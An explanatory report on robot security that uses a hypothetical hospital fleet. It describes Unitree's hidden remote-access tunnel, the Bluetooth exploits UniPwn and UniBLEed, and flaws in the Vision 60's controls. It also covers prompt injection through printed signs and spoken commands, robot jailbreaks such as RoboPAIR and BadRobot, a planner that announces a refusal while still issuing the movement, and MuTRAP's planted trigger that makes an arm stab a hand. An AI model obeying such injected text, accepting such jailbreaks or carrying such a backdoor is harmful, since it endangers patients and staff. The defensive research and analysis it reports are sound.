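Energize Lab gave no substantive answer when Azdoufal and The Verge first contacted it, but it later apologised. According to TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike*, the company said that it had closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing replies remotely and suspended the robots' long-term memory. The company's statement is so far the only evidence of these changes. Suspending the memory is a sensible precaution because a false entry could keep affecting conversations after the intruder had lost access.

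### When the maker is the unknown party

The servers that wrongly accepted Azdoufal's commands can also accept commands from the maker's staff. Writing about the Romo, TechSpot notes that smart home companies, and potentially their employees, can have extensive access to customers' private lives. Customers may not know that this access exists or when somebody uses it.

In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported an undocumented remote-access service on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The service, CloudSail, started automatically and opened a tunnel to outside servers whenever the robot had an internet connection. Anyone with the right key could list the connected robots and reach them through the tunnel. Using such a key, the researchers found about 1,900 devices that had connected over time, though few were online when they looked.

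They had good evidence that the service existed and that one key gave access to many robots through it. Its purpose is harder to establish. A support tool left over from development and a deliberate means of spying could look the same on the robot, and a list of connected machines doesn't show that the maker ever entered one. The public entry for the flaw, CVE-2025-2894, uses the word "backdoor", meaning a hidden way in, which describes what the service allowed, whatever Unitree intended.

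Unitree replied that somebody had unlawfully obtained the management key of a third-party service, and that it had changed the key and shut down the service. These steps address the immediate danger, but the reply does not explain why buyers hadn't been told about the tunnel. It also confirms how much depended on one key.

The G1's transmissions concern data leaving the robot more than commands reaching it. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre recorded the humanoid sending reports to two outside addresses every five minutes without notifying its operator. The recordings are direct evidence of regular contact and of the status data in the messages the researchers decoded. That interval suits reports of battery levels and motor temperatures, but live video would need a separate stream carrying much more data.

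The researchers go beyond these measurements when they call the robot a Trojan horse for surveillance. The G1's ability to send out sound and pictures doesn't establish that anyone in China watched or listened through a particular robot, or that the maker set up the reports for spying. Many connected machines send status data to help their makers find faults. Whatever the purpose of the reports, the lack of notice is a fair complaint, because owners can't refuse reports they don't know about.

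The location of the servers is partly an inference, because a network address identifies the organisation that holds it more reliably than the place where a machine stands. Location can determine which government may demand the data, a concern behind some import limits, but it doesn't keep strangers out. Azdoufal, for example, was in Spain when he reached data that DJI said it stored on servers in the United States.

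In September 2025, Unitree responded to the wider research on its robots with a general assurance that it had completed most of the fixes for the security and network problems users had found. It said it would release them soon. An owner can check whether a G1 still sends reports by recording its traffic at the router for an hour, which would cover 12 of the five-minute intervals. Even if the content is encrypted, the recording will show the destinations, times and amounts of data.

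### How much access a maker needs

Makers have good reasons to keep some access. A robot with a flaw in its firmware stays vulnerable until somebody updates it, and many owners won't do it themselves. When researchers criticised the update function of one of its drone apps, DJI (2020) defended the function as serving a "very important safety goal". Support staff may need to see the camera feed from a stuck robot. If a maker discovers that a batch of brakes can fail, it could prevent injuries by remotely stopping every affected robot before technicians can reach them.

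None of these purposes requires permanent access to everything.

| Purpose | What the maker needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | A way to offer new software, which the robot checks before installing | Live pictures, sound or steering |
| Support | Fault logs, and a session that the owner opens and can end | A tunnel that is always open |
| Recall | A message that brings the affected robots to a safe stop, and contact details for their owners | The power to send robots to new destinations |

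DJI and Shark protected their customers by repairing permissions on their own servers. Customers didn't have to do anything, and neither company needed to access anyone's vacuum. The repairs support central maintenance of the servers, but they offer little evidence about whether a maker should have broad access to its customers' robots, including the ability to drive them.

Updates are the strongest reason for a robot to connect to its maker, but also the most dangerous part of that connection, because whoever controls them can replace all the robot's other protections. Refusing updates is probably the greater risk for most owners, since it would leave known flaws open for years. A permanently open support tunnel is much harder to justify. It saves the owner a few minutes when something breaks, but leaves a way into the robot even when no support is needed.

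An owner can limit the maker's access with a firewall that lets the robots contact only the update servers. The iLife vacuum stopped working a few days after its owner did much the same, so this setup is worth testing before purchase. In the example fleet, the hospital could block one robot's other connections for at least a couple of weeks and see whether it still delivers. The hospital would also learn whether nurses could still order deliveries if the maker's servers failed.

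## Access from nearby: Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and the robot's internal network

Many robots also accept messages over Bluetooth, over their own Wi-Fi network, or through a socket on the casing. A firewall that lets robots contact only the update servers does not stop someone in the corridor from sending such messages from a phone. The messages can bypass the hospital's router and the maker's servers, so there may be no record of them in either place. But the sender must be nearby or have left a device nearby, which narrows the search for a culprit.

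### Why a new robot has to accept messages from strangers

When a hospital unpacks a robot, the robot has no Wi-Fi password and no record of its owner. It can't reach the maker's servers without the password, so it can't look up whoever sends it. For this step, many makers use Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link found in ordinary phones. The owner's phone connects to the robot and sends the Wi-Fi network's name and password, which the robot uses to join the network.

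The hospital must be able to reopen this setup channel after the first day, because it may later change its Wi-Fi password or move the robot to another building. A maker could keep the channel closed until someone presses a button on the robot, which opens it for a few minutes, or enters a code printed under a locked cover. The button is weaker protection on a public ward, where any visitor can reach it.

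A cheaper method is to put the same secret key into the app and every robot, so the factory doesn't have to give each robot its own. But anyone who extracts the key from one robot can then pose as the owner of any of them. Default passwords have the same weakness. Sabouri notes that the default login for Xiaomi's four-legged CyberDog is public, so anyone who gets onto the robot's network can log in unless the owner has changed it.

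### UniPwn: one key for every robot

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who had earlier reported the hidden tunnel in Unitree's Go1, published UniPwn, an attack on the company's newer robots. It allowed an attacker within Bluetooth range to gain root access without touching the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the ordinary errors that made this possible.

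Unitree encrypted the setup messages, but every robot's firmware contained the same key, which Makris had already posted online in July. The firmware let anyone set up the robot if they sent a fixed word encrypted with that key, when it should have required a secret unique to that robot. An attacker who passed this check could submit Wi-Fi details just as the owner could.

The robot then passed the network name and password to a script without checking them for commands. If an attacker had written a command into either field, the script ran it. The script had root access, which is far more than a robot needs to join a network, so the attacker's command had root access too.

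Treating the two fields as plain text is a small change that would have prevented the attacker from gaining root access, but a stranger with the key could still have moved the robot to a different Wi-Fi network. Giving each robot its own key would have been the better single fix, despite the extra work at the factory, because it would have kept strangers out of the setup channel altogether.

The researchers' published demonstration only restarts the robot. Makris warned that an attacker could also plant software that runs whenever the robot starts, copies its data and blocks new firmware. An owner who found out late might be unable to repair the robot with an ordinary update.

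The attack works on Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 and its G1 and H1 humanoids. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) adds the R1, a humanoid missing from the official list. The robots share the flaw because all Unitree models use firmware descended from the same code, according to the US government's entry for the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the affected firmware as versions up to 1.4.4 on the G1 and H1, and up to 1.1.8 on the Go2 and B2.

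A higher version number is encouraging but doesn't prove that the flaw is gone. That September, Unitree said it had completed most of its fixes but didn't name a release that contained them. Later research on the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model from the G1, found that each robot had its own setup key. This suggests that Unitree replaced the shared key on that model, but it doesn't show whether Unitree did the same on the Go2 or B2.

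*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence of weak setup on the Go2. The team analysed the robot's app, radio traffic and hardware and found built-in keys, predictable login messages and Wi-Fi passwords that leaked. The servers also linked robots to accounts so loosely that an outsider could cancel the rightful owner's registration. The team calls all ten of its findings previously undocumented, which overstates their novelty if the built-in keys include the one Makris had posted months earlier.

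Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network until a fix arrived. Turning off Bluetooth would stop a Bluetooth attack, but ordinary owners may have no setting for it. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." An isolated network wouldn't stop the attack, but it would limit what an intruder could reach from the robot afterwards.

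### UniBLEed: a separate key, handed to the wrong person

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack, UniBLEed, on the G1 EDU. Each robot now had its own key, which it gave out only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. However, the servers did so for anyone with a Unitree account. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes the attack chain in detail.

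| Where the error was | What the system should have checked | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth setup service | Whether the sender had paired with the robot | The encrypted package containing its key |
| Maker's servers | Whether the account owned that robot | The key itself, and with it the Wi-Fi setup commands |
| Wi-Fi setup script | Whether the details it received were only text | The power to move the robot to the attacker's own network |
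| Memory of the Bluetooth program | Whether the incoming text fitted the space reserved for it | A command run with root access |

The last error is a buffer overflow, a long-known programming mistake. When a program accepts more text than it has room for, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to make the program run a command. Operating systems make the attack harder by placing programs at random memory addresses. Laflamme found the address through a separate flaw in the robot's chatbot, so this chain took considerably more skill than UniPwn.

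The easiest way to block the attack was to add the missing ownership check, which Unitree did on its servers in July 2026. The same kind of error had exposed the Romo and Shark vacuums. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Laflamme confirmed that the change stops the attack as he had carried it out. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a copy of the robot's key.

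Even after the server repair, a former employee whose account is still linked to the robot could get in by requesting the key, and someone who obtained the key before July might still be able to use it. Limiting the length of incoming text would have stopped the final step even against them, but unlike the server repair, it requires new firmware on every robot. The server records may also help an investigator by showing which account requested a robot's key.

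*Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, a notice from the security company VulnCheck, lists firmware up to and including 1.5.2 as affected. It says an attacker needs no credentials, which fits the robot's side of the attack chain but omits the account needed to obtain the key. Paganini writes that any G1 within Bluetooth range is at risk, while The Hacker News describes the effect on models other than the G1 EDU as unconfirmed. The narrower claim is safer because Laflamme's findings concern the G1 EDU.

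Nobody has independently confirmed a firmware release that fixes the robot. The Hacker News could not verify one in Unitree's guidance at the end of August. The vulnerability feed HOL (2026) still listed the fixed version as "Not reported" after the official record changed on 8 September. Owners can therefore treat the server repair as real protection against strangers, but they should assume the flaws on the robot remain.

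### Three ways to lose control of a Vision 60

Operators steer the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics, from a tablet over the robot's own Wi-Fi network or a mobile phone network. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, describes three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of the robot's app. An attacker has to be on the local network to use them, but doesn't need a password for the robot's controls.

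The control page had no login. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open it, watch the cameras, drive the robot, change its sensors and start or pause its tasks. They could also send the emergency stop command, which could cause an accident if the robot was on a staircase or in a doorway. The network password was the only barrier, and everyone who had ever used the network would have known it.

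The next flaw let a second controller join during a legitimate session. The robot didn't properly check who was connected or whether the app was genuine, so an attacker with a modified app could watch the live video and give some commands. The operator stayed connected and received no warning. In the example fleet, a porter steering robot 12 with a tablet might notice it pulling to the left and blame a worn wheel. A list of connected controllers on the operator's screen would expose the intruder, and allowing only one controller to drive at a time would keep the porter in charge.

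An intruder could also shut the rightful operator out. The robot and tablet didn't use cryptography to verify who had sent a message or whether someone had changed it on the way. An attacker on the same network could place their own computer between the two, block the operator's messages and substitute others. INCIBE warns that the operator might then be unable to regain control. If both sides had signed their messages with a secret key, the robot would have rejected the substitutes, but the attacker could still have blocked the operator's messages.

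Getting onto the network may not have been difficult. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an earlier notice with the same title, reported that researchers had found the robot's encrypted Wi-Fi credentials in version 0.27.2 of the app. It also reported that the robot's internal router accepted any device plugged into one of its sockets, so a visitor could attach a small wireless access point and later connect from a distance. The two notices cover different versions, and it is unclear whether these ways in still exist in 5.5.0.

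Sources disagree about whether Ghost Robotics has fixed the 2026 flaws. INCIBE's July notice says no solution has been reported, while vuln.today's *Vision 60*, an automated collection of security notices, says a "vendor patch is available" but names no release. The disagreement probably comes from a "patch" tag on a link in MITRE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), the entry in the public register. The link leads back to INCIBE's notice, and the entry repeats that there is no reported solution.

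OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) also reported no update on 3 August, but an AI system wrote that assessment, apparently from the same record, so it adds little evidence. The available evidence therefore shows no confirmed fix. Ghost Robotics may have released one without telling INCIBE, so an owner who hears of a patch should ask for its version number and then check whether the control page requires a login.

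### How one program can reach the motors

If a robot's middleware doesn't authenticate the programs that send messages, an intruder who controls any one of them may be able to move the robot. Even a compromised camera program can publish a driving command, and the motion controller will carry it out because it can't verify which program sent it.

This can work while the planner is still running. Suppose robot 12's planner sends 10 commands a second to wait, and a compromised camera program sends 90 a second to drive at full speed. If the controller always follows the latest message and the messages are evenly spaced, it will follow the camera program about nine-tenths of the time. Someone reading the planner's log would see only correct commands to wait, and might conclude that the motors were faulty.

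Laflamme's other discovery on the G1 EDU shows a similar route on a real robot. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* describes a bridge that passed messages from the local network into the robot's middleware without a login. The robot's chatbot also accepted uploaded documents without checking where it was saving them. An attacker could upload a file into a folder that another program treated as safe, then use middleware messages to make that program run it with root access. The attack took five such messages, according to Paganini.

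The chatbot did not need write access to that folder, and the program that ran the file did not need to accept instructions from the bridge. Requiring a login on the bridge would have stopped outsiders on the network from starting this attack. It would not have contained an intruder who was already inside the chatbot. Containing such an intruder requires limits on what each program may send and read.

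Listening to a robot's internal messages is even easier than sending them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1's internal messages were unencrypted, and that anyone monitoring the local network could access its sound, camera pictures and laser scans. The 2025 version of the Vision 60 also ran ROS 2 without authentication, so a person who plugged an access point into one of its sockets could have read the robot's data without any further check.

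In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, the journalist Qiao (2025) describes watching a researcher from the security firm Darknavy take over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. A light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, it stopped responding to its own controller, and it rushed at Qiao, swinging its fist. A colleague of the researcher explained that the attacker first gains remote control and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly.

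The article omits what the flaw was and whether the robot's firmware was current, so we can't tell from it how many other robots are vulnerable. It does give a plausible reason why such attacks work. Most of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers the year before, and they often came with remote login and direct motor control switched on for developers. Laboratories need these functions but hospitals usually don't, so a hospital buying a robot should ask the maker to switch them off before delivery.

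### Whether an attack can spread from robot to robot

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable because a compromised robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and attack them, "creating a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". A botnet is a group of compromised machines under one attacker's control. The claim makes technical sense because every affected robot accepted the same key, had its own Bluetooth radio, and gave the attacker enough control to repeat the attack from it.

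CISA's assessment, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), lists the flaw as not automatable. This seems to contradict the researchers, but it may reflect the need to be nearby, which prevents an attacker from scanning the internet for victims. A compromised robot that moves around a building can bring the attack within range of other robots on its own. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that the spread would depend on how owners configure, update and operate their robots. These factors affect how far an attack spreads, but not whether a robot can pass it on.

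The practical evidence comes from very small tests. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, a compromised humanoid took control of a second robot within minutes, although the second robot had no network connection. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* describes the same demonstration, which was by Darknavy. It shows that disconnecting a robot from the internet doesn't protect it from other robots nearby.

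Laflamme tried UniBLEed on two G1 robots in one room. A worm would need the second robot to compromise a third, and neither his test nor the one in Shanghai appears to have gone that far. UniBLEed was also limited as a worm because it needed Unitree's servers to unlock each new robot's key, and one repair to those servers stopped it everywhere. UniPwn needed no server, so Unitree could not stop it centrally.

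An outbreak grows if each compromised robot infects more than one other on average. That depends on how many vulnerable robots it meets and the share of attacks that succeed. If each one meets three uncompromised, vulnerable robots, a 50% success rate leads to an average of 1.5 new infections (3 × 0.5), so the outbreak grows. At 30%, the average is 0.9 (3 × 0.3), and the outbreak shrinks. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for robots.

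| Average number of cases, starting from one robot | 50% success | 30% success |
|---|---|---|
| New in round 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| New in round 2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| New in round 5 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Total after round 5, including the first robot | 20.8 | 4.7 |

These are averages, and luck matters while few robots are compromised. Even at 50%, the first robot has a one in eight chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of failing to compromise any of its three neighbours. At 30%, an outbreak would reach an average of about ten of the 50 robots in the example fleet before dying out. Growth also slows once most neighbours of compromised robots are already compromised.

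A test on two robots is too small to distinguish these situations. One successful attempt is consistent with a success rate of either 50% or 30%. An estimate useful for planning would need many attempts, with robots at different distances, behind walls and on different firmware.

The number of meetings between robots matters as much as the success rate, and a hospital can partly control the number of meetings. If all 50 robots charge overnight in one room, each is within range of 49 others, and a success rate of just over 2% is enough for an outbreak to grow. Separate charging rooms would reduce the number of meetings, although robots from different rooms could still pass each other in the corridors.

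Updates can help before they reach the whole fleet. If an attack succeeds half the time and the hospital installs a working fix on 20 of its 50 robots, chosen at random, the average success rate falls from 50% to 30%. If each infected robot meets three others, this reduction makes the outbreak shrink instead of grow, although the 30 robots without the fix remain as easy to attack as before.

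## Commands that reach the robot through its AI model

A visitor might still redirect a hospital's robot by talking to it, even if the hospital had fixed every weakness described so far, from the maker's missing permission checks to the shared Bluetooth key. This is because the robot's AI planner can't reliably distinguish a visitor's words from an authorised order.

### From a request to a movement

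A language model continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To use the model as a planner, engineers give it a text describing the robot's job, the actions it can perform and its surroundings, along with the user's request. The model continues this text with a plan. According to Popular Science, if someone asks for a sliced apple, the plan includes finding the apple, putting it on the cutting board, finding and grabbing a knife, and cutting. Ordinary software then matches each step to a movement the robot can already perform.

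Many planners also use camera pictures. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model with the formula y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)), where I is the picture and p is the written instructions. The functions f_v and f_t convert these into numbers of the same kind, and the language model f_l combines them into an output y, such as "stop" or "continue". The model therefore processes the words on a sign in the picture together with the owner's instructions, and nothing in the formula gives the owner's words priority.

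A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself. According to *VLA-Hijack* (2026), one prominent group of these models treats physical control as a language task and predicts movements much as other models predict words. A model of this type in the example fleet might divide the range from 0 to 1.5 metres a second into 256 numbered speeds. Several times a second, it would pick the number that best fitted the picture and the instruction. There may then be no written plan to check.

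### Why a secure connection does not settle the matter

Suppose a nurse logs in and sends robot 12 to ward 4 with a box of medicine. The server confirms her identity and role, and the order travels over an encrypted connection. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice telling delivery robots to leave their boxes at the reception desk, and the planner changes the destination.

The hospital's own planner sends the new driving command through the robot's middleware while the robot is carrying out a valid order. Digital signatures would confirm all of this, but they can't show that the change of destination came from a piece of paper. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has powers that the person misleading it lacks.

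*AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists the ways such text can enter: typed messages, writing in pictures, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's memory, and other AI agents. An instruction stored in memory can take effect days later, as could have happened with the Eiliko toy's altered memories. In a fleet, one misled robot might pass the instruction to others in its messages. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied injected instructions in multi-robot systems, but only in a simulator that doesn't model injury or damage. It measured whether the robots carried out the injected actions, so any resulting harm has to be inferred.

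### A stranger's voice

Voice assistants in phones and smart speakers had this problem before robots did. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University in China played commands at frequencies too high for people to hear, and the assistants' microphones picked them up as speech. Two years later, a team from Japan and the United States got a similar result by shining a laser of varying brightness at a microphone, even through a window. Studies reviewed by Surve and colleagues found that inaudible commands can also get past voice authentication. A bystander would hear nothing, so a robot that obeyed such a command would seem to move by itself.

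Those attacks used commands that the assistants already accepted from their owners. At GEEKCon, the Shanghai competition where one compromised humanoid took over another, researchers from the security firm Darknavy went further and gained control of the robot's computer with a spoken sentence. Fanatical Futurist's *cascading chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) identifies the target as a Unitree humanoid costing about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) and places the flaw in its built-in AI agent, a model connected to programs that act on its output. Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) reports that the robot hit a mannequin over the head after a single spoken command.

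A blog and an investment firm are weak sources for a technical claim, but the researchers' own account supports the main point. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, Qu writes that one spoken or typed sentence made the agent drop its restrictions and led to root access.

Two things had to go wrong for this to happen. The model treated a stranger's sentence as an instruction, and the software around the model let that instruction reach the operating system with full privileges. The second error is much easier to correct. If the agent could only choose from a short list of actions such as waiting, following or waving, a stranger might still make the robot wave but could not take over its computer.

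We can also learn little from the demonstration about attacks from a distance. Qu claims in a summary of the talk that the team could control any Unitree robot connected to the internet, while a second description, by Qu, Xu and Xiao, limits this to any connected G1. Either way, controlling the robot from a distance depended on a flaw in the cloud service, since a voice carries only across a room. The team also used flaws in Bluetooth, long-range radio and the live video connection. In a separate demonstration, a hijacked Unitree robot rushed at Qiao, who doesn't mention a spoken command, so that incident shouldn't count as a second test of the voice attack. Nobody can tell from a stage demonstration how often the spoken command would work in a noisy corridor.

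One defence is to compare the speaker's voice with recordings of authorised users. This suits a home better than a hospital. Suppose each of the 50 robots hears 20 remarks a day from strangers that sound like orders, and the voice check wrongly accepts 1% of them. The fleet would then obey ten of these remarks a day. A recording or imitation of a nurse's voice would be accepted more often than a random stranger's voice, and the check would also reject some nurses with colds.

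To block inaudible commands sent by ultrasound, the maker has to fit microphones that suppress it. Filtering the recording afterwards comes too late, because the microphone itself has already converted the ultrasound into the frequencies of ordinary speech. A narrow laser beam will usually hit only one microphone, so a robot with several can reject a "voice" that the others didn't pick up. These measures only establish that somebody really spoke, so it is safer to let anyone ask a robot to wait or move aside, but to require confirmation in the nurse's app before it changes its destination or opens its box.

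### Signs and notes in the robot's view

Burbano and colleagues tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle. They parked a second vehicle in front of it, so it should have stopped, and then put up a sign with an instruction to drive on. They photographed the scene from the vehicle's camera with different lighting and positions. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to drive on in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, an openly available model, the figures were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign.

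GPT-4o identified in its written reasoning that the vehicle might crash, so the camera had worked. But the model then took the sign as evidence that driving on was safe.

The team designed these signs by using software to search for wording, colours and placement that worked across many pictures. In a simulated drone landing, the signs raised GPT-4o's rate of wrong decisions to 72.8%, compared with 25.5% for well-chosen words in plain black and white. Simple notes also worked in another experiment, so a visitor with a marker pen could still pose a threat.

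Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a short printed note. They asked three AI models to plan where a robot arm should put an item. Across 5,400 trials with 20 different notes, GPT-4o followed the note in 27.0% of cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. A note wishing the reader a nice day never had an effect. The trials measured only the models' plans, and no robot moved. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

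Notes written as ordinary labels, such as one naming a default basket, never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. Stating the sorting rule in the command made both models easier to mislead because a note could then replace the rule.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. The models had therefore treated the note's conflicting text as an instruction and given it priority. Qwen did better, but in about 80% of the failed attacks on it, its reasoning didn't mention the note, so a larger or brighter note might work better.

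The team then tried three defences. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Telling the model to ignore text in the picture | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Having the same model check the plan in a separate request | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model receives the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

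The averages make the first defence look stronger than it is. Two of the 20 notes still misled GPT-4o every time under one of the commands, even though its instructions were to ignore text in the picture. Someone who can test notes in advance will use one of those two.

Covering the text stopped every attack, but Samarakoon and colleagues point out that some robots have to read labels, including those on medicines. A robot may also need to heed a warning. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two trials on a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one, the model planned to pack a toy although a handwritten note warned that its paint was wet. In the other, it refused a legitimate request because of a phrase in a nearby artwork. A filter that judged whether the text was relevant gave the right result both times, but two trials are too few to show how reliable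 it is.

A more practical defence is to mark each input with its source, such as "order from a logged-in nurse", "speech from an unknown person" or "text in a picture". If only the model receives these marks, it may fail to follow them, as with any other text. Ordinary software can enforce them more reliably by limiting what each source may change. In the hospital, a sign marking a lift as out of order could change robot 12's route, but only the nurse's order could set its destination. A simple program would reject any plan that ended somewhere else, whatever reason the model produced.

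Burbano and colleagues object that authentication of this kind works only where the trusted people form a known group. On a public road, a vehicle may have to follow a sign held by a road worker it has never encountered. They argue that the robot must instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. The objection is fair for roads and disaster zones, but the models they tested were bad at making that judgement. A hospital knows its staff, so it can use the stricter rule with few drawbacks.

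### Patterns that disrupt movement without words

An attacker may not need words to mislead a vision-language-action model. *VLA-Hijack* found that such models first locate the robot's own arm in the camera picture and then plan its motion. It used a printed-style pattern that acts as a false arm, so that the model plans from the wrong position. Across 12 models, robots failed their tasks 63.7% of the time on average with this pattern, compared with about 18% to 21% with earlier ones. The tests transferred patterns from real images to simulated robots, so the rate on physical machines could be different.

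The figure shows that a pattern can make the robot fail its task, but not that a stranger can choose where the arm goes. Other attacks aim only to stop the robot. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) mentions one, FreezeVLA, that leaves the robot persistently unresponsive. In a hospital, this would stop a delivery and perhaps block a corridor.

Checking the source of words doesn't protect against a visual pattern that misleads the model. The robot's joint sensors offer some protection because they measure the arm's actual position, and a picture can't alter their readings. A safety filter that relies on those sensors and on separate distance sensors can still halt a dangerous movement when the model has misread the scene.

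### Persuading a model to drop its restrictions

Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore this training. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection but notes that attackers often combine the two. In a jailbreak, the person giving the command may be a legitimate user. For example, a nurse who is allowed to order deliveries still has no right to make the robot block a fire exit, however cleverly she words the request.

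In 2024, an automated method called RoboPAIR searched for wording that would make robots carry out harmful requests. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that it succeeded every time in three settings, including a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner and a Unitree Go2 with GPT-3.5. The harmful tasks included blocking emergency exits and colliding with people. RoboPAIR also checked that the robot could execute what the model wrote, because harmful text cannot move a robot unless the robot's software accepts it as a command.

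A more recent paper, *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026), tested a real robot arm with a GPT-4o planner. The researchers rewrote 20 harmful requests as actions that sounded innocent but had a harmful physical effect. The planner accepted 18, and the arm completed 12. In one trial, the arm moved to a toy figure and clipped its hair in the gripper. The researchers chose the 20 requests as representative examples, so the 60% completion rate may not apply to other requests. The arm failed to complete six accepted requests, but such failures will protect people less as robots improve.

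The rewriting worked because "move the gripper to this point and close it" passes a check on the wording, but whether it is harmful depends on what is at that point. Checking only the movement can also fail, because the arm may stay within its speed and force limits while doing something nobody should have asked for.

*BadRobot* got robots to perform forbidden actions through ordinary spoken conversation. One weakness it used is that a model's words and actions can differ, so a robot might announce a refusal while its planner issues the movement anyway. Software can compare the two and stop the robot when they disagree. For an investigator, a recorded refusal doesn't prove that the robot stayed still.

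Someone can persuade the model without being present. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) placed text on walls and other surfaces in the robot's view, which made the model either bypass its safety training or stray from its task. In its benchmark, this was 2.5 times as successful as *BadRobot*'s approach, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. So training a model to refuse is useful as an extra layer, but a hospital can't rely on it to keep users within their permissions. Even a persuasive request can't raise the speed limit if the planner has no technical means of changing it.

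### A trigger planted before delivery

An attacker who can influence a model's training can hide a command in it before the robot reaches its owner. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), presented at the robotics conference IROS 2026, showed this for household robots. The paper assumes a common arrangement in which a large general model stays unchanged on a server, and each robot adds a small set of trained values, called a soft prompt, that adapts the model to its job. The attack alters only the soft prompt.

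The team trained the planner on 5,000 descriptions of household activities, such as reading a book or making coffee, with matching plans. They added a made-up trigger word to some requests and paired those with a harmful plan to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. After training, the planner produced normal plans for normal requests and the harmful plan when a request contained the trigger word.

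The researchers tested seven open models, from GPT2-Large to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with up to eight billion parameters. Average success for each trigger was between 97.3% and 100%. These averages include partial credit, so a plan that finds and grabs the knife but cuts nothing scores two-thirds. Each incomplete plan loses at least a third of its credit, so an average of 97.3% means that at most about 8% of plans were incomplete. On requests without a trigger, the models avoided the harmful steps at least 99.4% of the time.

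An attacker can also plant many triggers at once. With 20 in one model, the least effective had a 98.1% success rate, and other words set off the attack by accident in 1.6% of cases. When the team picked 20 triggers by hand instead of using its selection method, the accidental rate rose to 40.3%, and an owner would soon notice attacks that frequent. In another test, two triggers in the same model produced two different harmful plans.

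For the physical test, the researchers put a toy apple, a toy knife and a plastic hand on a table in front of a robot arm on a wheeled base. They asked it to serve the apple and added the trigger. The arm placed the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and brought it down on the hand. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Popular Science and Van Wonderen, 2026) gives a different trigger from the one in the paper, but this hardly matters, because a trigger works only in a model trained to respond to it. The demonstration proves that a robot can carry out such a plan, although the success rates come from generated plans.

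Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only household tasks and no proprietary models, which they couldn't access. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could do this to a commercial planner in a hospital. All seven models are also small by current standards. The supply problem carries over more easily to other settings. Van Wonderen quotes a press release in which Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the team, warned that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and might use one trained by a third party.

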